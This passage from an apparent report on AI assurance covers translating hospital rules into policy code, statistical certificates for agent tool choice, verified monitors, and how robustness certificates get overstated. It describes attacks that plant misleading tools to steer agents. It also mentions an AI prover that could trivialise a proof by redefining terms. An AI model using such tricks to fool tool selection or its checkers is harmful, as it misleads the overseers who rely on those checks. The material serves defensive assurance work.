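Hospitals write their rules in prose, so someone has to translate them into a formal policy. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to translate the rules into Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. A conventional program checks each draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. Another language model assesses whether the draft matches the prose.

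Mondl and colleagues used 88 rules that an earlier team had written in prose for an agent working with medical records. The earlier team had coded 23 of the rules by hand, and Mondl and colleagues report that their automatic policy covers more. When they replayed recordings of agents at work, 29 of their formal rules blocked at least one action. Fifteen of these came from the prose rules, and a language model had transcribed the other 14 from the earlier team's code.

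Their main measure is how often the policy blocks an agent. It blocked 167 of 300 ordinary runs that already complied with the 23 hand-coded rules, and 85 of the 86 runs that tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence of wider coverage, but a policy that forbade every change would have blocked all 86. The two rules that blocked most often require the agent to restate which patient it means and to get confirmation before it writes. The recorded agents may never have had the opportunity to do either. The study did not measure how many tasks an agent could still complete under the policy, and without that figure nobody can tell whether the translation is thorough or overly strict.

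*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains why it is hard to prove that a prose rule has been translated correctly into a formal one. A correct translation would allow and deny the same actions as the prose in every possible situation. But prose is ambiguous, so any automatic check of the match can only be probabilistic. The hospital's rule, for example, may leave unclear whether patient data includes the time of an appointment or an X-ray without a name on it. Whoever writes the formal rule has to decide these cases and is therefore making policy.

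Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which language models translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. The translations were syntactically valid 96.1% of the time, but they had the right meaning in only 24.8% of cases for GPT-4o and 34.2% for the best specially trained model. Current models probably do much better, but the kind of error matters more than the rate. A syntax checker accepts a well-formed rule with the wrong meaning, and every later proof is then about the wrong rule.

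Nobody may notice a mistake that makes a policy too lax until data leaks, whereas doctors complain within a day if the policy is too strict. The supplier should therefore have people write the few most important rules directly in the formal language and test each rule on examples it must block.

### Statistical certificates for choosing tools

When no rule can settle in advance which action is right, a supplier can still estimate how often the agent gets it right. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, do this for agents that choose tools from an open registry, where anyone can publish a tool with a misleading name or description. Their method, LLMCert-T, works as follows:

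1. It draws a user request at random.
2. A language model invents five misleading tools and adds them to a pool of 300.
3. A search program shortlists ten tools, and the agent picks one.
4. The language model sees the choice and replaces its five tools with new ones, for ten rounds in total.
5. The trial counts as a success only if the agent picks a suitable tool in every round.

After 1,000 trials, the method computes a 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability of success. The bound was 0.20 when the invented tools had official-sounding names or were near-duplicates of real ones. It was 0.65 for tools that asked for administrator rights, 0.73 for tools whose descriptions made the agent refuse, and 0.75 for tools with a related but different purpose.

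An upper bound on an agent's success rate can prove that the agent performs poorly, but a compliance file has to show that it performs well, which requires a lower bound. The same trials could provide one. For example, an upper bound of 0.20 corresponds to about 180 successes in 1,000 trials, which would give a lower bound of about 0.16.

Yeon and colleagues compare these bounds with the agents' accuracy on the original pool, which was between 71% and 77%. But that accuracy is for a single choice, while the bounds are for ten good choices in a row. For one round, the upper bound fell from 0.81 without invented tools to 0.50 with official-sounding ones, which is still a serious weakness but much less dramatic than 0.20.

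The figures also depend on an AI judge, which helps decide whether a tool was suitable. The judge agreed with humans on 93% of 200 audited outcomes. Correcting the false positives found in the audit moved the two lowest bounds by up to 0.05, more than twice the sampling margin of about 0.02. The stated 95% confidence covers only sampling error, not the judge's errors or the possibility that an attacker writes more persuasive descriptions than the small model used in the tests. The agents also ran on fairly small open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

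The X-ray supplier can avoid most of this problem with a conventional rule. Its assistant needs only three tools, so a monitor can block every other tool, including the misleading ones. The assistant could still choose the wrong tool from those three, and the supplier would have to measure how often it does.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes guarantees about what an AI system does to the world, not only about which tools it calls. Such a guarantee needs a world model, which describes how the system's surroundings respond to its actions; a safety specification, which states the property that must hold; and a verifier, which shows that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The result may be a proof or a bound on a probability.

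The rule about patient data is a very small example, since its world model contains only events, dependencies and addresses. A guarantee that the assistant never delays treatment of a fracture would require a model of how patients react to advice, how fractures heal and when doctors step in.

One objection is that such a model will be wrong somewhere. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a world model is safe, because errors at any stage, from observation to feedback, can lead to unsafe decisions. A model that predicts most patients well may fail for the few who hide their symptoms, who may be the ones at risk.

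*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says that the world model need only be detailed enough for the specification and the setting, and that it should err on the side of caution where possible. For example, the model could assume that any patient might ignore a warning, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on predicting whether a patient will follow it. But under enough pessimistic assumptions, the assistant's only provably safe advice may be to see a doctor.

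*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that agents can learn world models whose error is measurable, and can detect and correct departures from the specification as they operate. But even a small error adds up over many steps. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, the bound on its chance of being wrong at least once in 100 steps is 10%. The error is also measured only in situations the agent has already met, and its own actions may lead it into new ones where that measurement may not hold.

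The specification is an equally serious difficulty. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that words like "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context in ways that formal policy languages cannot express. This is a serious obstacle to guaranteeing harmlessness in general, but a much smaller one to guaranteeing limits on a drug dose or a robot's speed. The proposal is most convincing for engineered systems with known physics, but even there, the proofs about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks did not rule out collisions.

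### What cheap proofs change

AI systems now write large machine-checked proofs in days. An assessor does not have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a small, conventional program checks every step. The effort of verifying a monitor used to be a good reason for a supplier to run an unverified one, but that is quickly changing.

A proof checker cannot check whether a theorem is worth proving. An AI that had to prove that no patient data reaches an outside address could make the task trivial by defining every address as "inside", and the checker would accept the proof. A human reviewer would have to catch the trick by reading the definitions. For the hospital's rule, the definitions might fill a page, while the proof about the monitor's code could run to thousands of lines.

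When proofs take little effort to produce, it is also easier to find mistakes in a specification. The supplier could ask for proofs of dozens of short statements that a doctor can judge at a glance, such as "a former employee never receives a record" or "patients can always receive their own results". The second would expose a policy that is too strict, which a theorem about what the policy must block never does. When a statement is false, the attempt to prove it often produces a counterexample that shows what to fix.

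Suppliers have to assume complete mediation largely because the mail server, browser and download service around an agent are too big to verify by hand. If AI can verify them, a supplier could replace part of that assumption with proofs, although someone would still have to specify what each service may do.

When proofs are easy to produce, most of the difficulty with software properties moves from proving them to specifying them, and the proofs help with some of the specifying too. Very little changes for properties of patients, because no theorem can establish whether a record belongs to the right person or whether someone will follow advice.

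### Evidence that assessors already know

A monitor that enforces a written policy is conventional software. It has requirements, code that engineers can trace to those requirements, and tests, so an assessor can treat a proof about it much as aviation authorities treat proofs about other programs.

| Agent guarantee | Closest conventional evidence | What the assessor still has to check |
|---|---|---|
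| A monitor enforces a written policy (FORGE, LLMbda) | Verified access-control software | Whether any action bypasses the monitor, and whether the labels are right |
| A solver finds no gap in the policy (ActGov) | Analysis of firewall rules | How often the language model fills in a field wrongly |
| A language model translated the policy from prose | A draft of the requirements | Each important rule, read by someone who knows the hospital |
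| A bound on how often the agent chooses well (LLMCert-T) | A statistical reliability test | Whether the sampled cases are realistic and the judge is accurate |
| A guarantee relative to a world model | Results from a simulator | Whether the simulator matches field data |

The first two rows come closest to what assessors already accept, because assessors do not have to judge what a neural network has learned, except for the model that fills in ActGov's fields. Both rows also suit the AI Act's requirement for measures against attacks, because the supplier can name the exact action each rule prevents.

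Unlike a certificate for the model, a proof about the monitor still holds if the supplier replaces the language model, because it doesn't depend on the model's behavior. The supplier would still have to measure how many tasks the new model completes under the policy. If the supplier adds a tool, it has to show that the tool's actions pass the check and that its results get the right labels.

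## How certificates are overstated, and how to word the claim

A supplier can compute a certificate correctly, deploy the right model and still mislead people by describing the result carelessly. The X-ray supplier's "70% certified accuracy at l2 radius 1.0" is true but incomplete, and its sales department might shorten it to "certified robust AI". Research papers and company announcements also overstate narrow results as broad claims, often while describing the limits fairly elsewhere in the same document.

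### From a narrow result to a broad claim

A robustness certificate usually comes from a tool that the supplier ran itself, but the word "certified" suggests that an authority has approved something. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports interviews about labels for AI systems in which one interviewee linked trust to approval by professionals, and many liked the idea of a central body that issues the labels.

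*From regulation to innovation*, a World Economic Forum article by Gervais Ducouret and Iranfar (2025), states that "Certification proves trust in practice". Iranfar works for CertX, a certification company. Under the heading "Certification in practice", the article describes how German regulators approved a Mercedes-Benz system for automated driving at 95 km/h. The same list includes studies of skin-cancer classifiers and a project called ZeroDefectWeld, which used AI to find faulty welds on radiographs, but the article mentions no certificate or approval for either. It explains that high-risk systems need a conformity assessment before sale, and presents Article 15 as a path that such welding systems could follow.

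The welding example also treats a project's results as if finished products had achieved them. The article moves from the finding that AI can detect weld defects to "safer builds, faster delivery and more reliable assets". The X-ray supplier would make the same mistake if it supported its product by citing a certified accuracy published for ImageNet photographs, because the product uses the same method.

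A guarantee about small edits can be overstated as a guarantee of safety. In their abstract, Cheng and colleagues claim "a deterministic certificate of safety" for language models. Even a correct version of their theorem would show only that changing a few tokens does not alter the model's decision to refuse or comply, and that decision may be wrong. They do limit the claim, in the same sentence, to variants "within a provable radius".

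The output of Levy and Perl's statistical tools is an estimate that depends on a fitted normal curve, but they call it a "definitive, auditable upper bound" on the true failure rate and "an ex-ante safety guarantee". Their braking example contains no measurements, but they describe it as "validating that the statistical properties of the framework hold" in realistic conditions. In the next sentence they concede that full validation would require a real deployed system. In a candid section on limitations, they warn against over-reliance on statistical certificates and note that industry has not yet adopted the tools. The abstract includes the word "definitive" but none of these warnings.

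Companies more often advertise certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Such a certificate concerns how an organization runs its AI work. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts this focus on organizational processes with the AI Act's focus on individual systems. Announcements can blur the difference:

- The consulting firm BCG (2026) lists "Assurance that AI outcomes are designed to maximize performance" among the benefits for its clients.
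- Version 1 (2026), an IT services company, correctly describes the standard as a framework for management processes, then refers to "our certified AI solutions".
- AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs* are more careful. They limit the certificate to the company's AI management process for a listed set of services, and tell customers that they are not "automatically certified by association".
- IBM describes stress tests of its Granite models as going "Beyond certification requirements", which keeps evidence about the models separate from the certificate.

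BCG and Version 1 were writing about governance, so a buyer who took their statements as evidence of model robustness would be reading too much into them. If the X-ray supplier has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it belongs in the file's quality management section and does not support the 70% figure.

Researchers have warned about overstatement for years. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) pointed out that robustness certificates cover only a limited range of inputs. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) warns that a guarantee "does not mean we understand the model" or that deploying it is completely safe. The same paper also expresses the hope that guarantees will give people "some improved sense of security" when they use such products, which is welcome only if the products are more secure in the ways those people care about.

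### The "security theater" argument

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security". A company that takes "certified" to mean "secure" may see no need for other protections. Attackers can then exploit the difference between the security the company thinks it has and what it actually has.

Audits could make this worse. Cullen and colleagues note that a small organization may be able to satisfy an auditor simply by recording its certificates. The certificates would then influence the audit without anyone using them to manage a risk.

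Cullen and colleagues accept that any improvement is worth having, even if it is incomplete, but they expect the false sense of security to divert attention from other defences and from improving the model. Another objection is that certification is still a research topic for technical users, so explaining it to everyone else can wait until there are products. They answer that technical users also need to know the limits, and that co-workers without a technical background will rely on the same results.

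The replies are mathematically right that a valid certificate never makes a model easier to attack, as long as the attacker cannot see the radii. The dispute is about how people behave, and Cullen and colleagues call for research on how the presentation of certificates affects users' expectations. The closest evidence comes from differential privacy, another mathematical guarantee that companies advertise to people who cannot check it.

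### How people understand formal guarantees

Differential privacy protects individuals by adding random noise to data or statistics. A parameter, ε, limits how much one person's data can affect the result, and smaller values mean stronger protection. Like a certified radius, ε has no obvious meaning to a layperson, and a guarantee based on either can be true but useless in practice.

In an experiment reported in *Understanding Risks of Privacy Theater with Differential Privacy* (Smart, Sood and Vaccaro, 2022), researchers asked people to share which of 200 websites they had visited, and explained that software would first change some answers at random. If the software changes 1% of the answers, ε is 920 and the researchers receive about 198 correct answers out of 200. If it changes 49%, ε is 9 and each answer is close to a coin toss. A company could call both versions "differentially private",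 so the term alone can overstate how much privacy people get.

Participants thought they understood the explanations but did poorly on comprehension questions. Fewer than 25% changed their minds about sharing after reading about the protection. Most had already decided, for example because they trusted the researchers or felt they had nothing to hide.

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected more than 70 real descriptions of differential privacy and wrote six representative ones. In two surveys with 2,424 respondents in total, the descriptions raised expectations of protection haphazardly, and sometimes misleadingly. None of the six made people more willing to share their data.

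Descriptions of differential privacy can mislead because the term covers two arrangements. In the local version, noise is added to each person's data before it leaves their device. In the central version, an organization holds the raw data and adds noise only to what it publishes. *Models Matter* (Smart, Nanayakkara et al., 2024) lists five ways someone's medical history could get out: a hacker, a court order, an employee, a published chart, or sharing with other organizations. The local version protects against all five, but the central version protects only against the published chart. Similarly, the X-ray supplier could label its product "certified" whether it ships the smoothed classifier or the plain one.

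Better explanations help. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension*, found that people understood more when a description of differential privacy explained the consequences instead of the definition or the process. In a survey of 698 people, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues found that a label listing what is and is not protected was a promising way to set accurate expectations. Describing the process alone was not enough, but adding a short description of it to the label increased trust. *What Are the Chances?* (2023), a survey of 963 people, found that stating the risk as odds worked better than showing examples of noisy output.

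*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how people respond to a proof about AI. Its 520 participants imagined investing up to €100,000 through an advisor. Some saw a human advisor, and the rest saw an AI advisor with no quality label, one certified by a testing organization, or one with a mathematical proof.

| AI advisor | Trust (1 to 5) | Confidence in understanding the advisor (1 to 5) | Median investment |
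|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 3.16 | 2.95 | €50,000 |
| Certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €50,000 |
| Formally verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €65,000 |

Only the difference in confidence was statistically significant. Tausch and colleagues suggest that the higher median investment may reflect an unconscious effect of the proof, but their tests are also compatible with no effect. News of a gain or loss had a much larger effect. Participants rated the advisor's dependability at 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, although the text partly attributed both outcomes to the market.

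The higher confidence is slightly worrying because the study did not test whether participants understood the advisor better. They had read that the proof ensured the AI "reliably delivers the results it is supposed to deliver". A real proof would cover only a stated property, such as never recommending a risky portfolio to a cautious client.

These studies give limited support to the "security theater" argument. People misunderstand formal guarantees, but the guarantees mostly did not change their behavior, so there was little complacency to observe. This finding may not apply to assessors and professional buyers, whose job is to act on such evidence. An assessor who misreads a certificate may waive a test that would have found a fault.

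Nobody appears to have tested how assessors or buyers read a robustness certificate. *SoK: Usability Studies in Differential Privacy* (Dibia, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies, whose participants were either ordinary users or technical staff. Tausch and colleagues name professional buyers as a group for future research. For robustness in general, *A.I. Robustness* (2022) could only predict that user studies would reveal a lack of guidance on choosing metrics and methods, as studies of fairness had. A simple and useful experiment would be to give assessors differently worded versions of the same file and ask which further tests they would require.

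### What a misleading claim can cost

Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a company that gives a notified body or national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover. If a notified body asks how the X-ray device resists adversarial examples, a supplier that cites the 70% figure but omits that hospitals run the plain classifier gives a misleading reply, even though the figure is correct.

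Article 7 of the Medical Device Regulation covers brochures, which this fine does not. It bans labels, instructions and advertising that could mislead users or patients about a device's safety or performance, for example by claiming properties the device does not have. EU law also prohibits falsely telling consumers that a public or private body has approved a product. "Certified robust" could amount to such a claim, depending on the context, but a supplier can easily avoid the question by naming who computed the certificate.

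US authorities have acted against unsupported claims about AI. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that IntelliVision, which sells facial-recognition software, lacked adequate evidence for its claim that photos and videos could not trick its system. The settlement bars the company from making such claims without competent and reliable testing. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI that summarizes patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which the attorney general considered probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to rules on explaining what its advertised metrics mean and how it calculates them.

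Both cases are relevant to robustness certificates, although neither involved one. IntelliVision's claim was about resisting deliberate deception. The Pieces figure was a technical metric, as certified accuracy is, and hospitals could not interpret it without its definition.

Loose wording can also create contractual obligations. Under the US Uniform Commercial Code, a seller's factual statement about goods can become a warranty if it is part of the basis of the bargain, even if the seller never calls it a warranty. A supplier that promises a network "robust against adversarial attacks" could be in breach after one successful attack of any size. If the supplier instead promises only a certified accuracy on an agreed test set, an attack that rotates the image would not put it in breach.

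### A template for the claim

Owotogbe and colleagues define a robustness claim as an assertion that an identified system will maintain stated behaviour under specified conditions, judged by stated criteria. They proposed requirements for robustness audits and asked 128 practitioners to rate them, and 81% of the ratings were favourable. One requirement is that an audit state the system's boundary, the types of disturbance, the assumptions and the justified exclusions.

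Differential privacy offers a precedent for standard disclosures. After Apple initially declined to publish its privacy parameter, ε, researchers worked it out from the software and found much weaker protection than academics usually consider reasonable. One of the inventors of differential privacy has called for a public registry of such parameters. *We Need a Standard* (2025) reports interviews with 12 experts about what a privacy label should disclose.

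The template below does the same for robustness certificates. The X-ray supplier's details are fictitious.

| Slot | What to state | The X-ray supplier's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Product version and hash of the weights | Version 3.2, hash in the test report |
| Property | What stays the same, and whether it is also correct | The class stays the same and is correct |
| Norm and radius | Size, scale and point of measurement | l2 size up to 1.0, on pixel values from 0 to 1, before rescaling |
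| Share of inputs covered | Counts, in total and for each class | 700 of 1,000; 250 of 400 with a fracture, 450 of 600 without |
| Confidence level | Method, error probability, and whether it applies per input or to all inputs together | Randomized smoothing, at most 0.1% per image |
| Test population | Source, dates and selection | Random sample of adult wrist and ankle X-rays from three hospitals, 2025 |
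| Deployment environment | Hardware, number format, plain or smoothed classifier | Smoothed classifier, σ = 0.5, 32-bit arithmetic, listed graphics card |
| Exclusions | Likely changes and attacks outside the guarantee | Exposure, rotation, positioning, other scanners, poisoned training data |
| Expiry events | Changes that end the guarantee | New weights, number format, noise level or image preparation |

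With these entries, the supplier's sentence becomes a paragraph:

> On 700 of 1,000 test X-rays, version 3.2 of the classifier gives the correct answer, and no change to the pixel values (scaled from 0 to 1) with an l2 norm of up to 1.0 alters that answer. These include 250 of the 400 X-rays that show a fracture. We computed the certificates ourselves by randomized smoothing, with at most a 0.1% chance of error for each X-ray. The test set is a random sample of adult wrist and ankle X-rays from three hospitals in 2025. The result applies to the smoothed classifier, which the device runs in 32-bit arithmetic on the hardware listed in the annex. The device uses fewer noisy copies of each X-ray than we used to compute the certificates, so it sometimes gives no answer and can, rarely, give a different one. The result does not cover brightening the whole image by one grey level, rotation, repositioning,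 other scanners or poisoned training data, and it does not show that the answer is right for a new patient. It no longer applies if we change the weights, the number format, the noise level or the image preparation.

This version is about 20 times as long as the original, but an assessor can check almost all of it. It also shows that the certified share is only 62.5% for fractures, where an error does the most harm.

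The confidence slot needs care because the 0.1% error probability applies to each image separately. A supplier that wants to say "all 700 certificates hold" with 95% confidence has to lower the error probability to 0.005% per image, because 1,000 × 0.005% is 5%. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, this raises the share of votes an image needs for a radius of 1.0 only from about 97.87% to 97.91%.

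The expiry slot covers events that make the certificates inapplicable to the product. A new scanner or a different group of patients only makes the 70% figure out of date, so the supplier should list such events separately as reasons to draw a new test set. If the supplier bought the network from another developer, it should also state who can change the weights and how it would learn of a change. Practitioners in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues asked for a requirement on outside components, which the original list lacked.

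Few radiologists will read the full paragraph, so the instructions for use need a shorter version focused on consequences. The supplier could write: "For 70 of every 100 X-rays in our tests, the answer was correct and protected against extremely small changes to the image. This protection does not cover a barely visible brightening of the whole image." A lock symbol or a seal would be a bad substitute. Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues report that some Chrome users thought the browser's lock icon meant a website was safe, when it referred only to the connection.

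### Where the claim sits in an assurance case

An assurance case starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into smaller claims that evidence can support. For the X-ray device, the main claim might be that it is robust enough, under Article 15, to help emergency doctors find fractures. The last column of the table records what would defeat each smaller claim, so that the supplier looks for contrary evidence as well as support.

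| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Very small changes to pixel values rarely alter a correct answer | **The robustness certificate**, attacks on the certified images, matching hashes | A successful attack within the radius, or a device that runs the plain classifier |
| Outsiders cannot easily alter or swap images, or tamper with training data | Access controls, signed image files, penetration tests, records of data sources | A tester who replaces an image unnoticed |
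| Ordinary noise, exposure and positioning cause few errors | Tests with real variations, against thresholds set in advance | A common exposure setting with many missed fractures |
| Answers are accurate for the hospital's patients | Fresh X-rays with expert diagnoses, with results by age group and scanner | A group of patients with a much higher error rate |
| Doctors notice or can tolerate the remaining errors | Trials with radiologists, a monitor for unfamiliar images | Doctors who accept wrong answers without looking |
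| The evidence stays valid after release | Change control, monitoring in use, the list of expiry events | An update that nobody checked against the list |

The certificate appears only in the first row, and it isn't enough there on its own. That row should also cover the 300 uncertified images, because whether "rarely" is accurate depends on them too. The supplier could attack those images directly and report how many correct answers changed.

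An assessor can set the certificate aside and reread the other five rows to check whether the file relies on it too heavily. Those rows should be just as convincing as before. If the row on exposure and positioning now has no evidence, the supplier was using the certificate in place of a test it never ran.
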